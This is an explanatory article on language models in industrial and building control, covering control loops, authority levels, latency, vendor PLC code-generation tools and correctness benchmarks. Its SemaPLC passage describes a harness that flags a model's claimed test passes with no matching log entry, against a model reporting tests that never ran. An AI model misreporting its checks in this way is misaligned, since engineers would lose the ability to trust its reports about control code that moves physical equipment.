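# Language models in industrial and building control: deployments, failures and safety standards

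## What is a control loop, and where can a language model enter it?

Industrial and building control is the engineering of systems that keep physical quantities at chosen values, such as the temperature of an office, the level in a tank or the speed of a conveyor. Conventional computers have done most of this work for decades, and large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are a recent addition. Engineers use them to draft code for factory controllers, operators consult them in control rooms, and experimenters have let them choose heating settings and plan the work of robots. The effect of a model's error depends heavily on where its output enters the control system, because a wrong command to a valve takes effect at once, while a wrong answer on a screen does nothing until somebody acts on it.

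### From a thermostat to a plant network

A thermostat set to 21 °C controls the radiator in a room. When a sensor measures 19 °C, the thermostat opens the radiator valve. The room warms, the sensor measures again, and a little above 21 °C the thermostat closes the valve. This is a control loop, a cycle in which a controller reads sensors, computes a command, moves equipment and reads the sensors again. The 21 °C is the setpoint, the controller's target value. The valve is an actuator, a device that acts on the process. The loop is "closed" because the effect of each command shows up in the next measurement. A heater on a fixed timer has no such feedback. NIST, the US standards institute, calls that arrangement open loop in its 2023 guide to the security of operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitors and changes physical equipment.

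A valve that is only ever open or shut makes the temperature swing. The standard refinement is PID control, which sets the valve opening *u* from the error *e*, the setpoint minus the measurement:

*u* = K₁·*e* + K₂·∫*e* d*t* + K₃·d*e*/d*t*

The proportional term (K₁) makes a larger correction the further the room is from its target, the integral term (K₂) removes persistent error, and the derivative term (K₃) damps overshoot. A computer can do the arithmetic almost instantly, and the same history of readings always gives the same output.

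In a factory or a large building, this job usually goes to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that runs machines by repeating a short program many times a second. In each repetition, called a scan cycle, the PLC reads its inputs, runs the program and writes its outputs. Engineers can write the program in Structured Text, the text-based language of the international standard IEC 61131-3, where part of the thermostat might read `IF RoomTemp < Setpoint - 0.5 THEN HeatValve := TRUE; END_IF;`. Each scan has a deadline. *AMORT-V1* (2026), which tests whether cryptographic checks slow a controller down, reports that none of 210,000 scans missed a deadline of 10 milliseconds. Median response times were between 3 and 14 microseconds, depending on the configuration. The slowest response took 317 microseconds, which matters more to a control engineer than the medians because every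 scan has to meet the deadline.

Now put a supervisory computer above the PLC. It never touches the valve. At ten in the evening it sends the PLC a setpoint of 17 °C, at six in the morning it sends 21 °C, and in between the PLC goes on opening and closing the valve by itself. NIST describes such nested loops as normal practice, with cycle times from milliseconds to minutes. The supervisory layer has different names in different industries:

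- A distributed control system (DCS) is the networked set of controllers and operator stations that runs a process plant, such as a refinery, on one site.
- Supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) is software for watching and commanding equipment from a central place, often across a pipeline or a power grid. In NIST's example the control centre polls its field devices at intervals such as 5 or 60 seconds.
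- A building management system is the software and controllers that run a building's heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC) and other services. Its upper loops can be very slow: the simulated building in *One Agent per Zone* (2026) gets new settings every 15 minutes.

Engineers commonly draw these layers as the Purdue model, a numbered hierarchy of plant networks. The temperature sensor and the radiator valve are at level 0, and the PLC is at level 1. Level 2 holds the supervisory computer and the operator's screens for one process or area. Level 3 covers the whole site and includes the historian, the database of past measurements. Levels 4 and 5 are the business networks, with email, accounts and usually the connection to the internet. NIST advises owners to separate the plant's networks from the business networks and to control what passes between them. Language models mostly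 started at levels 4 and 5. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cyber-security agencies, describe them as typical of those levels, perhaps working on data exported from the plant, while simpler predictive models run at levels 0 to 3.

### Protection is a separate system

A hazard is a potential source of harm. In the heating example, the boiler that feeds the radiator can overheat and burst. A safety function is an action that brings equipment to a safe state when a specified danger arises. For the boiler, a dedicated sensor and relay might shut off the burner when the water reaches 95 °C. Process plants put such functions in a safety instrumented system, which has its own sensors, logic and actuators. The standard IEC 61508 defines safety integrity levels (SIL), a scale for how dependable each function must be.

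The safety system is separate so that the burner still shuts off however ordinary control fails, whether through a bug or a bad setpoint. NIST notes that designers historically kept the safety system physically and logically apart from everything else. Some newer products let the control and safety systems communicate or combine them in one device. This is convenient for operators, but the designer has to prove more about what the two systems share.

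### Language models, agents and MCP

A large language model generates text one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time, choosing each from probabilities that it computes from all the text so far. Developers usually add some randomness to this choice, so the same prompt can produce different responses. An agent is a language model that works in steps and calls software tools. In the cycle that *PLCBench* (2026) describes, the model selects an action, the surrounding software checks and executes it, and the result goes back to the model for the next step. The cycle repeats until the agent finishes or reaches a limit. It resembles a control loop and can become one if the agent has the right tools.

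The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common interface through which a language model reads from and writes to other software. Control Design's *What is model context protocol?* gives the example of reading a temperature probe. The AI application sends a short structured message with the names of a method, "read_plc_sensor", and a probe. An MCP server translates this into the PLC's addresses and industrial protocol, and returns 24.7 °C. An agent changes a room's setpoint in much the same way, by overwriting one number in the PLC's memory. The PLC's program stays the same and reads the new number on its next scan.

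MCP acts as a translator and does not itself protect against ill-judged writes. In *IndustriConnect*, Xavier, Jolly and colleagues (2026) built MCP adapters for industrial protocols and had to add their own safeguards, including a setting that disables all writes and a check that rejects numbers outside the range a PLC register can hold. Settings like these determine whether an agent can only monitor a plant or also change it.

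Two other techniques, both used in control before language models were, are often called AI. Model predictive control (MPC) uses a mathematical model of the process to choose the best next actions. For the room, the model might be T(k+1) = a·T(k) + b·u(k) + c·O(k), where T is the room temperature, u the heating power and O the outdoor temperature at step k. At every step the controller searches for the sequence of heating powers that minimises the sum of (T(k) − 21)² + λ·u(k)² over the next few hours, where λ sets the weight given to energy use relative to comfort. It applies only the first power in that sequence, then measures again and repeats the search. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a controller by trial and reward, usually in a simulator. The software tries heating powers, receives a score for comfort and energy use, and adjusts itself towards higher scores.

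Most MPC and RL controllers take in numbers and put out numbers, and contain no language model. Press coverage can easily blur this distinction, and the word "agent" adds to the confusion. The "agents" in *One Agent per Zone*, for instance, plan by active inference, which uses a probabilistic model of their surroundings rather than a language model. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (Neubauer, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 studies and found that conventional machine learning, MPC and RL remain more widely adopted for high-frequency control. It argues that language models add the ability to work with manuals, cryptic sensor names and operators' questions, which numerical controllers cannot use.

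### Five levels of authority

The Purdue model locates a computer in a network. A second scale, here called the authority level, describes how far a language model's output travels before a person looks at it. This scale is necessary because even an agent on a cloud server can change a setpoint in a PLC.

| Authority level | What happens to the model's output | Hypothetical example in the heating system |
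|---|---|---|
| Engineering tool | An engineer reviews it and installs it before the system runs | The model drafts the Structured Text for the valve; an engineer tests it and loads it into the PLC |
| Adviser | A person reads it and decides whether to act | The model flags a room that warms slowly and suggests a stuck valve; the operator sends a technician |
| Supervisor | It goes straight to a conventional controller as a new setpoint or task | The model lowers tonight's setpoint from 17 to 16 °C because the forecast is mild; the PLC still runs the valve |
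| Direct controller | It is itself the command to the equipment | Once a minute the model outputs a valve opening in per cent, and the valve moves to it |
| Safety function | It determines whether the equipment goes to a safe state | The model reads the boiler temperatures, and the burner shuts off only if the model's output is "stop" |

The boundaries are not perfectly sharp, because in nested loops one controller's command is the next one's setpoint. *AgentRoboCritic* (Du, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) analysed robots that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra moves by writing numerical targets for the arm and gripper, without a library of ready-made skills. Motor controllers still move the arm to each target. A fair rule is that a model is a direct controller when it chooses every successive movement or valve position, and a supervisor when a conventional controller could sensibly keep using the last target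 for some time. By that rule, the model controls these robots directly.

An adviser can also move up a level without any change to the software, because it effectively becomes a supervisor if the operator accepts every suggestion with a click. A low level does not guarantee low risk. An engineering tool is absent when the plant runs, but if the engineer misses a mistake in the code it wrote, that mistake executes on every scan with the full authority of the PLC. Official advice comes close to outright prohibition only at the top level, where CISA and ASD's ACSC write that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in OT.

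### Why the fastest loops exclude language models

A call to a language model adds delay in two places, and the interface adds the smaller delay. Xavier and colleagues timed their adapters on three industrial protocols and measured medians of 1.4 milliseconds for Modbus, 1.7 for MQTT and 7.3 for OPC UA, although the slowest 5% of OPC UA tasks took at least 105 milliseconds. They used mock devices on one computer, so a real network would add to these times. Control Design estimates 10 to 100 milliseconds for the MCP layer.

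Inference, the computation by which the model produces its answer, takes far longer. The research group Epoch AI tested OpenAI's models with reasoning switched off and a prompt of about 50,000 tokens. The first token took 1.3 seconds to arrive from GPT-6 Sol and 2.3 seconds from GPT-6.1 Sol. A PLC with a 10-millisecond cycle completes 130 scans in 1.3 seconds. Reasoning lengthens the wait. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 19 seconds per response from GPT-6.1 Sol at medium reasoning effort. Small models are quicker. In *LLMs for High-Frequency Decision-Making* (2026), a model with three billion parameters needed 1.7 to 2.5 seconds to produce a flight command. A specially trained version needed about 0.1 seconds, which is still ten times too slow for a 10-millisecond deadline.

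Pan and colleagues also measured how the delay affects performance, using video games such as Tetris and Snake. When the game paused during each response, GPT-6.1 Sol beat Jev, a much faster model that picks from a list of permitted actions, in five of six games. When the game kept running, GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 1.51 points out of 100 and Jev 13.51. Games are a loose stand-in for machinery, and Jev's low score shows that speed alone was not enough. Perhaps more usefully, the researchers then had the slow model study Jev's failures between games and write instructions for it, and Jev's average rose to 24.19 with no slow model in the loop. In the terms used here, the stronger model worked better as an engineering tool than as a direct controller.

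*Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025) describes a physical experiment close to the thermostat example. GPT-3.5 was connected to two small laboratory heaters, with a fan blowing on one of them, and had to hold their average temperature at a setpoint. The model proposed a power for each heater, and further model-based steps checked the proposal and sent it back if it looked wrong. A decision took 34 seconds on average. The root-mean-square temperature error was 1.26, against 1.14 for an ordinary PID controller, which is respectable for a program with no training in the task. But while the model worked, the heaters stayed at their last power and the readings moved away from its predictions, which led to extra rounds of correction and further delay. A current model would very likely make fewer physics errors than GPT-3.5, which is several generations old, but it would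 not necessarily answer sooner, judging by the 19 seconds for GPT-6.1 Sol.

The heater decisions took between 10.6 and 72.7 seconds, and this variation is a problem in addition to the length of the delay. An engineer can design around a long delay if it is fixed, but a cloud service's delay is unpredictable because requests queue behind other customers' requests, take different routes and sometimes fail. The same readings may also produce different commands.

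None of this matters much if the process is slow enough. According to *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026), the process dynamics set the latency budget, and a supervisory task that allows tens of seconds per decision can easily tolerate a cloud model. A room that gets a new setpoint every 15 minutes is one example. This is why the research surveyed in *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) uses a language model as a slow supervisor, working over seconds to minutes, above a conventional controller that works in milliseconds. In the survey's notation, the fast controller computes *u* = κ(*x*, θ), where *x* is the latest measurement and θ is the value the model last supplied, such as a setpoint. If a call to the model fails or times out, θ keeps its old value and the controller holds the room at the last temperature requested.

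Du and Chan treat a wrong answer from the model as an error δ in the settings θ. If the controller κ responds smoothly to its settings, the resulting error in the command is at most L·|δ| for some constant L, so a small mistake causes only a small disturbance, which a well-designed fast loop can absorb. They offer this as a design template, not a theorem, and it assumes that large errors are rare, which nothing in a language model guarantees. Engineers can limit errors from outside the model, for example by programming the PLC to refuse any setpoint below 16 °C or above 24 °C. This check would block a setpoint of 60 °C but would still allow 16 °C in a hospital ward on a winter night, which is too cold.

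## Who uses language models to write controller code?

Automation engineers write controller programs in an engineering environment, the vendor's software for programming, configuring and testing its controllers. *Spec2Control* (Koziolek, Braun and colleagues, 2025) puts this work at more than a year for a team of ten engineers on a mid-sized production plant. Since 2024 the large control vendors have been adding language models to these environments, and the users include machine builders, chemical companies and the vendors' own project teams. On the scale of authority levels these products are engineering tools, because a person is supposed to review the code before it reaches a running machine. The main change in two years is that the models do more before that review. The first products suggested blocks of code in a chat window, while the newest can set up an entire project.

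### Siemens: from copilot to agent

Siemens has sold a code-writing assistant since July 2024. The Industrial Copilot that Siemens (2024) presented that November wrote code in SCL (Structured Control Language), the company's version of Structured Text, and placed it in TIA Portal, the company's engineering environment. It also generated the operator's screen for the machine. It processed language with one of OpenAI's GPT models, running in Microsoft's cloud.

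The customer in that announcement was thyssenkrupp Automation Engineering, a builder of special-purpose machines. It used the copilot for a machine that inspects electric-car batteries, and planned to use it at its sites worldwide from 2025. Siemens described the copilot as "integrated" in the battery machine, but the tasks it listed, such as writing SCL and configuring sensors, are all part of engineering the machine. Nothing in the announcement suggests that a language model inspects the batteries.

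In April 2026 Siemens launched a more ambitious product, the Eigen Engineering Agent, at the Hannover Messe trade fair, as Elektroniknet's *AI agent for industrial automation with two new functions* reported. According to Siemens' *10 ways Industrial AI is changing how engineers work*, Eigen reads the function blocks (reusable pieces of control code), data types and operator screens already in a TIA Portal project, and writes SCL or ladder logic (a graphical language that resembles a relay circuit) to fit them. It then creates test routines and corrects errors that the compiler finds, and it can also configure motor drives and network connections from a spreadsheet. In June 2026 Siemens added two functions for the start of a project. One reads electrical design files, flags inconsistencies and adds the devices to the project, and the other turns a plain-language description of a machine into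 a complete TIA Portal project. The engineer reviews all this instead of building it from scratch.

On 25 November 2026 Siemens extended Eigen to SIMATIC PCS 7, its distributed control system for chemicals, pharmaceuticals, and oil and gas. Engineering a process plant starts with lists of thousands of sensors, valves and pumps, each with its own settings, and engineers currently copy most of this into the control system by hand. For each device on the list, Eigen selects a template from the project's library, uses it to create a chart, names the chart according to the plant's conventions and fills in values such as alarm limits and units. It then checks the result against the list and the customer's standards. When the engineer uploads a revised list, Eigen proposes changes only where the data differ.

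Eigen also answers questions about old, poorly documented plants, such as how a temperature signal reaches the shutdown logic. These answers are in one respect harder to check than generated code, because a compiler can reject faulty code but can't check an explanation. An engineer who trusts a wrong explanation of the shutdown logic may then make a bad change by hand.

Siemens puts two barriers between its Eigen agent and the running plant. The agent works in the separate PCS 7 engineering environment, and engineers decide what moves into production through the plant's usual tests and approvals.

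### Rockwell, Schneider, Beckhoff, ABB and CODESYS

Rockwell Automation, the largest American vendor, has an assistant that writes controller code. According to the company's manual, *FactoryTalk Design Studio Copilot*, the assistant can create programs and routines in ladder logic or Structured Text, assign a program to a controller and schedule it. Only users with the higher "Core" entitlement get these functions. The assistant can explain safety-related code but cannot modify it.

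It is less clear who approves the code. Control Global's *Let generative AI be your design Copilot* described an editor that highlights proposed changes and waits for the user's approval. But the manual also lists a command to undo the last change, which suggests that some edits enter the project before the engineer checks them.

Rockwell has since moved towards agents. In November 2025 it described "plan" and "build" agents that generate complete system applications from a set of objectives, according to ProFood World's *Rockwell Automation Charts an Autonomous, Human-Centered Industrial Future*. FactoryTalk Conductor followed in October 2026. *Rockwell launches AI orchestration platform for factories* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes it as a layer that connects agents across several Rockwell programs, including the programming environment Studio 5000, the controller emulator Logix Echo and the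 machine simulator Emulate3D. With those connections, an agent could write a program, run it on an emulated controller and try it on a simulated machine. Customers will also be able to add their own agents alongside those Rockwell has verified.

Schneider Electric's assistant generates and explains PLC code, documents old applications and writes test cases. The company's *Engineering at scale* (2025) calls human supervision "essential" and gives "determinism over probability" as a design principle. The model is still probabilistic, so that principle can only apply to the parts around it, such as the tested library blocks from which it builds programs. Payne's *Schneider Electric, Microsoft industrial automation AI* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the two companies presented agents that test control logic in simulation before anyone loads it onto hardware.

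The German vendor Beckhoff sells TwinCAT CoAgent, which produces textual and graphical code. Beckhoff's *TwinCAT PLC++ and TwinCAT CoAgent* introduced it as the successor to an earlier chat assistant. Beckhoff's *TwinCAT CoAgent* explains that a planning component passes parts of the work to specialised agents for PLC code, inputs and outputs, and operator screens. Customers choose the language model and can connect their own databases through MCP. Beckhoff presents the output as suggestions, and Greenfield's interview, *Beckhoff's AI-Powered TwinCAT CoAgent Software*, has a chapter on the company's recommendation that customers review the code.

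ABB's subsidiary B&R offers a chat-based copilot for PLC programming, and ABB's research centre developed Spec2Control for large process plants. CODESYS, whose programming environment runs on many manufacturers' controllers, has a product page for "AI-supported engineering". *SemaPLC* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists it beside Siemens' copilot as a vendor tool with AI assistance. These sources establish that CODESYS offers some AI assistance, but not what it writes or who has adopted it.

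### SemaPLC, step by step

Product pages rarely explain what happens between the request and the finished code. SemaPLC is an exception. Midea, the Chinese appliance group that owns the robot maker KUKA, developed it, and a proprietary version works inside iiQWorks, KUKA's engineering suite. SemaPLC is a harness, meaning the software around a language model that supplies it with tools and decides when its work counts as finished. The model is interchangeable. A task runs as follows:

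1. Reading the project. The harness retrieves the variable declarations, the interfaces of the existing function blocks and the project's build rules. The model has to reuse those names, and it edits only the section that the engineer asked for.
2. Generating code. The model writes Structured Text with the help of the developers' notes on control patterns, compiler pitfalls and the behaviour of code that repeats on every scan.
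3. Checking against the specification. The model works through a checklist from the developers. Does every output have code that sets it? Does a limit of 90 include 90 itself? What happens to the valve when a sensor fails?
4. Compiling. The compiler checks the syntax and whether the new code fits the rest of the project. The model repairs the earliest error and compiles again, since later errors often follow from the first.
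5. Running a test copy. The harness loads a copy of the program into a live runtime, forces its inputs to chosen values and records the outputs. The test instrumentation stays in the copy.
6. Repairing. Each failed check sends its log back to the model, and each type of check allows at most two repairs. When the repairs or the overall budget run out, the harness reports the task as incomplete and lists the open checks for an engineer.

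A repair that changes the program L to a different program L′ resets V, the record of checks passed or failed, to ∅, so every check has to run again. This applies even to a one-line change, because a small change to a starting value can affect several checks, and rerunning them all avoids relying on the model to identify which ones. The repair counters keep their values, so the model cannot gain extra attempts by altering the code. The harness also compares every claimed pass with the log of what ran and marks any claim without a matching entry as "unchecked", in case the model reports a test that never ran.

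One of the test cases, a section of a coking refinery, shows why compiling is not enough. The controller has to use a setpoint of 500 when the flow is low and 2,500 when the flow transmitter is faulty, and the fault takes priority. An older system, Agents4PLC, produced code that compiled and had roughly this structure:

`IF TransmitterFault THEN SP := 2500; END_IF; IF LowFlow THEN SP := 500; END_IF;`

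When both conditions hold, the second statement overwrites the first, and the plant gets the wrong setpoint. SemaPLC's first attempt also compiled but was wrong, because it used a single value for both conditions. When the harness forced a low flow in the test copy, the output was 2,500 instead of 500. After the model corrected the value, the earlier test passes no longer counted, and the new version passed both cases.

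Tu and colleagues acknowledge that the model derives both the code and the test scenarios from the same written requirement, so if it misunderstands the requirement, the code can pass the tests even though both are wrong. The specification check has the same weakness, because the model applies the checklist itself. The harness can establish that a given version passed the tests on record, but an engineer still has to judge whether they were the right tests. At KUKA, acceptance depends on plant-specific tests and on commissioning under an engineer's direction.

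SemaPLC's thoroughness takes time. For each task inside an existing project, it made about 34 requests to the model and took around six minutes. With the slowest model, the median time was 23 minutes. An engineer at a desk can usually wait that long.

### Spec2Control: from a plant description to a diagram

SemaPLC starts from a request about an existing program, while Spec2Control starts earlier, from the control narrative. In this document, which can run from five to more than 500 pages, a contractor describes in prose how a plant should behave. Koziolek and colleagues give the example of a fertiliser plant where acid may flow into a reactor only while the level is between 20% and 90%. Spec2Control turns the narrative into a function block diagram, in which lines connect ready-made blocks for sensors, valves and controllers.

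The process has seven steps. The system plans how to divide the narrative, then extracts one section at a time, typically two or three paragraphs. As context for that section, it gathers the library blocks it needs, the relevant control strategy (such as keeping two flows in a fixed ratio) and any existing logic. In the fourth step, a chain of prompts creates the blocks, connects them, sets their parameters and adds alarms and interlocks, which link two devices so that, for example, a high tank level stops a pump. A final model call checks that the result is complete.

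No language model is involved after this point. Ordinary software converts the output into a diagram and arranges it on the page. An engineer corrects and tests the diagram in the engineering environment, then loads it onto a controller. For the fertiliser reactor, the system produced 11 function blocks with 32 connections and 24 parameters. Processing whole narratives took about an hour with GPT-5. An engineer supervises throughout, and the system can prompt the engineer for a decision when its confidence in its choice of strategy is low.

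The two systems guard against errors in different ways. SemaPLC lets the model write freely in a text language, then runs the resulting code. Spec2Control restricts the model to blocks that ABB has already tested, the connections between them, numbers, and some simple logic. Tested blocks can still be wired incorrectly. In one trial, the model fed a valve's signal back into a controller, which ABB's experts considered incorrect. Spec2Control did not simulate its diagrams in the published evaluation and relies on the tests that plant projects already require, including simulation and a factory acceptance test. Koziolek and colleagues estimate that an engineer needs a median of 43 minutes to check the diagram for one section.

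### Code that may not leave the site

Control code can reveal how a company makes its products, and many owners treat it as a trade secret. Kersting, Rummel and Benndorf (2025), in *Vendor-Aware Industrial Agents*, built an assistant for Mitsubishi Electric's controllers because the company and its customers do not trust cloud providers, and some operators of critical infrastructure forbid cloud tools. Public models also handle Mitsubishi's dialect poorly. For example, engineers must register variables in a separate editor, and the programming environment rejects the declarations that a general model writes into the code.

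Kersting and colleagues used a small open-weight model, a 16-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek Coder, and compressed it to about 10 gigabytes so that it could run on a laptop. They had GPT-4.1 write practice tasks and solutions, kept only the solutions that Mitsubishi's compiler accepted, and trained the small model on those. Many of the small model's programs then compiled, but users preferred the cloud model. The local model often produced incoherent logic and could no longer explain its code. The researchers require a qualified engineer to review all generated code before deployment.

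When Kersting and colleagues tested the version that looks up manuals before answering, they used an OpenAI model for the lookup, even when the code-writing model ran on-premise. A site that wants no outside connection would have to replace that model or give up the lookup. KUKA's arrangement is simpler in this respect, as its engineers use two larger open-weight DeepSeek models on the company's own servers.

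On 3 December 2026, Rockwell Automation (2026) announced a demonstration of an agent that writes PLC code offline on a local industrial computer. The agent uses a version of Nvidia's Nemotron model that Rockwell trained further. Separate software blocks access to every file, network and system that the agent does not need for its approved task. This software runs outside the agent, which should make the restriction harder for a misbehaving agent to remove. Keeping the model on site protects the owner's secrets but does not improve the code, and a local model is often weaker.

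### Licences, pilots and running plants

The number of products available doesn't measure how much model-written code runs machines. A tool can have few buyers, a company can pay for licences that its engineers seldom use, and a pilot can end before any code reaches a plant.

Availability is the easiest of these to establish. Siemens sells Eigen by subscription, Beckhoff's *TwinCAT CoAgent* (2026) lists the assistant under a product number, and Rockwell's copilot has a manual. Schneider's tool was still in beta testing when ProFood World covered it, with a wider release due in 2026. Its user guide, Schneider Electric's *EcoStruxure Automation Expert AI Assistant, User Guide* (2025), came out in December 2025. Headlines can mislead, however. FactoryTalk Conductor "launched" in October 2026 but will probably not be on sale until the first quarter of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Rockwell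 and NVIDIA Demonstrate Offline AI Agent for Local PLC Code* (2026).

Siemens provides the clearest evidence on paid licences. Some time after the June additions, it counted more than 100 companies in 19 countries using Eigen. In November it reported customers in more than 30 countries and said the number of paid licences had more than tripled between July and October 2026. That is fast growth for a product in its first year, but Siemens did not say how many licences it had sold. Rockwell's survey is even weaker evidence. It found that a third of manufacturing operations are "AI-augmented", a term that could include camera inspection for scratches, which need not involve a language model.

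Pilots are fairly common. BASF is among the first companies to test Eigen for PCS 7, and the hydrogen producer H2E Power has piloted the Schneider and Microsoft system. ABB tried Spec2Control in several commercial projects, including a desalination plant and an asphalt factory. In October 2025, a software team was turning the prototype into a product. Spec2Control needed a separate set of prompts for each block library, which may slow its spread to new industries.

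KUKA has gone further than a pilot, and its engineers have used the agent on several internal projects. One engineer described an urgent order for which the team finished all the PLC code in a day, ready for use on the customer's site after a holiday. The engineer's account does not cover commissioning. The thyssenkrupp battery machine is the other near case, but Siemens did not say how much of the machine's code the copilot wrote or how much of the copilot's code the engineers kept.

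Some model-written code is very probably running in factories by now, since more than 100 companies have a tool whose main purpose is to produce it. But none of these vendors' accounts identifies a working plant and the parts of its program that a model wrote. Once an engineer has edited and approved the code, the PLC runs it like any other program. Unless the project's records note where the code came from, a technician looking for a fault years later may have no way to tell.

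## How often is the generated controller code correct?

None of the vendors' accounts gives an error rate for model-written code in a running plant, so the best evidence comes from benchmarks. Their results vary widely. Several include GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from April 2026. Of the short PLC programs it wrote, 97% compiled and 84% gave the right outputs. When its programs controlled a simulated machine, they completed 63% of all tasks and 25% of the hard ones.

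### Four tests of a program

| Test | What a pass establishes | An error that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Compiling | The code follows the language's rules and fits its declared variables | A valve opens when it should close |
| Formal verification | A stated property holds for every input the checker considers | The property itself is wrong, or nobody stated the one that matters |
| Scan-by-scan execution | The outputs match a trusted program's for a fixed list of inputs | A command comes before the machine is ready for it |
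| Plant simulation | A simulated machine finishes the task without breaching a safety rule | The real machine behaves differently from the simulated one |

Early research concentrated on whether generated code compiled and passed formal verification. *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (Kersting and Benndorf, 2026) summarises the results. LLM4PLC, a 2024 system that returns compiler and verifier errors to the model, raised the rate of successful generation from 47% to 72%. Agents4PLC divides the work among several agents. With GPT-4o, it produced verifiable code for 68% of easy tasks and 42.3% of medium ones, but the test set had only 23 tasks. AutoPLC, which looks up similar programs and the vendor's functions before writing code, reported high compile rates. These figures are now mostly out of date, because the models were much weaker than current ones and compiling is no longer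 the main obstacle.

*Compilation Is Not Correctness* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares how many generated programs compile with how many behave correctly. Its benchmark, CycleBench, has 301 tasks built from existing Structured Text programs, which serve as references. The benchmark runs each generated program and its reference with the same inputs and simulated clock, and compares every output after every scan. Of GPT-5.5's programs, 96.68% compiled and 84.39% matched the reference throughout. Across all eight models, an average of 84.93% compiled and 74.63% matched.

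One of the failures was a shift register, a row of four bits that should each move along one place when a pulse arrives. The reference copies the last bit first, so that no old value disappears before the program has used it:

`Q3 := Q2; Q2 := Q1; Q1 := Q0; Q0 := D0;`

GPT-4o wrote the same assignments in the opposite order, starting with `Q0 := D0`, so the new value was copied into all four bits in a single scan. With the register at 1111 and a new bit of 0, the output was 0000 instead of 0111. Two scans later, a reset cleared both registers and the outputs matched again, so a test that checked only the final scan would have passed the program.

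Such temporary errors are common. Chen and colleagues took 157 programs that compiled and ran but gave wrong outputs, and repeated the comparison while checking fewer scans. Checking every fifth scan missed 34 of the failures, and checking only the last scan missed 98. These errors matter for machinery because even a one-scan error can physically open a valve.

The largest group of errors (27%) concerned how the program updated its outputs. Arithmetic and boundary mistakes made up 22%, and mistakes in timing or call order 16%. A typical call-order mistake is to run a timer block before giving it the current scan's inputs, so it uses the previous scan's values. The average success rate fell from 87% when the reference program had at most 20 lines to 49% when it had more than 80, and real plant programs can be far longer than that.

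### What formal verification adds and misses

Running a program tests only the inputs that somebody chose. In formal verification, a tool called a model checker examines every input and state within a mathematical model of the code. It either proves that a property always holds or returns a counterexample, a sequence of inputs that breaks it. One method, k-induction, proves that a property holds for every scan by showing that it holds for the first *k* scans and that, whenever it holds for *k* scans in a row, it also holds for the next one.

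A checker can find rare combinations of events without anyone having to think of them. One example is the low flow during a transmitter fault that Agents4PLC's code mishandled in the coking refinery. A checker given the property "whenever the transmitter is faulty, the setpoint is 2,500" would find that combination.

The checker often gives no result. Tu and colleagues ran one on 1,293 programs that SemaPLC had generated. It gave a result for about three quarters of the properties in programs without timers or decimal numbers, but for none of the 174 properties in the 32 programs with timers. This is a serious gap because control code depends heavily on timing.

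A proof also holds only for the controller that the checker assumes. *ESBMC-Arduino* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) gives the example of a tank alarm that a checker proves safe if it assumes 32-bit integers, but that fails on an Arduino Uno, a cheap board that can serve as a small PLC. The level sensor reads from 0 to 1,023. The program multiplies the reading by 100, divides by 1,023 to get a percentage, and sounds the alarm at 80%. At a reading of 898, the tank is 88% full and the multiplication should give 89,800. But the Uno's ordinary integers have 16 bits and cannot exceed 32,767, so the result wraps around to 89,800 − 65,536 = 24,264. The program then computes 23%, and the alarm does not sound.

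The checker needs the range of possible inputs as well as the 16-bit setting. Dantas and colleagues checked 123 existing PLC programs for overflow at 16 bits and got warnings for 54 of them, all false. One warning was for `IN1 - 5`, which overflows if IN1 is −32,764, a reading the sensor input can't produce. Once the researchers limited inputs to between 0 and 1,023, all 54 warnings disappeared. The checker then proved 32 programs free of overflow and left 91 undecided.

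Real overflows of this kind seem to be rare. None of the 341 Structured Text programs in one library multiplied by a constant of three or more digits. Dantas and colleagues did not study model-written code specifically, but the same limits apply to it. If a prompt omits the target board, nothing in it indicates that the code needs a wider integer.

### PLCWorld: a simulated machine responds

In a plant, a wrong command can change later sensor readings, but CycleBench cannot reproduce this because its inputs are fixed in advance. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) therefore connects each program to a simulated machine. In every scan, the program computes outputs from the sensor inputs. The simulator then computes the machine's next state from its current state and those outputs, and uses the new state to generate the sensor inputs for the next scan.

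The benchmark, from October 2026, has 100 tasks. Half are motion control, such as moving a table into position, and half are material handling, such as picking up a part and passing it on. Easy tasks involve one basic function, medium tasks link several functions within one job, and hard tasks involve independent jobs that need the same equipment, such as two requests for one shuttle. Each task runs under several conditions, such as a faster or slower gripper, for a total of 473 task-condition pairs. Kim and colleagues derived the tasks from 2,201 industrial files and documents, and four practitioners reviewed them.

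PLCWorld scores success and safety separately. A program succeeds if the machine reaches its goal by the deadline, with the required events in the right order. It violates safety if it breaches a stated constraint at any moment, for example by moving an axis before an interlock allows it. Cases where the program could not run count as failures in the success rate but are excluded from the violation rate.

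Six models each wrote three programs per task, in one attempt and without tools or feedback. That gives 3 × 473 = 1,419 cases per model.

| Model | Passed the entry check (%) | Success (%) | Safety violation (%) | Execution Gap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.2 | 62.6 | 16.6 | 37.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 82.5 | 61.2 | 14.9 | 30.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.4 | 53.4 | 21.1 | 33.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.5 | 49.2 | 26.3 | 49.5 |
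| Qwen3.5-Plus | 65.1 | 38.3 | 27.1 | 46.9 |
| GPT-4o | 15.4 | 2.2 | 26.5 | 87.7 |

Success rates fell sharply on hard cases, which the averages do not show. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 83.96% of easy cases and 84.09% of medium ones, but only 24.51% of hard ones. Its safety violations also rose on hard cases, occurring in 32.24% of material-handling cases and 65.12% of motion cases, compared with fewer than 2% of easy cases in either category. Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.5-Plus completed no hard motion cases.

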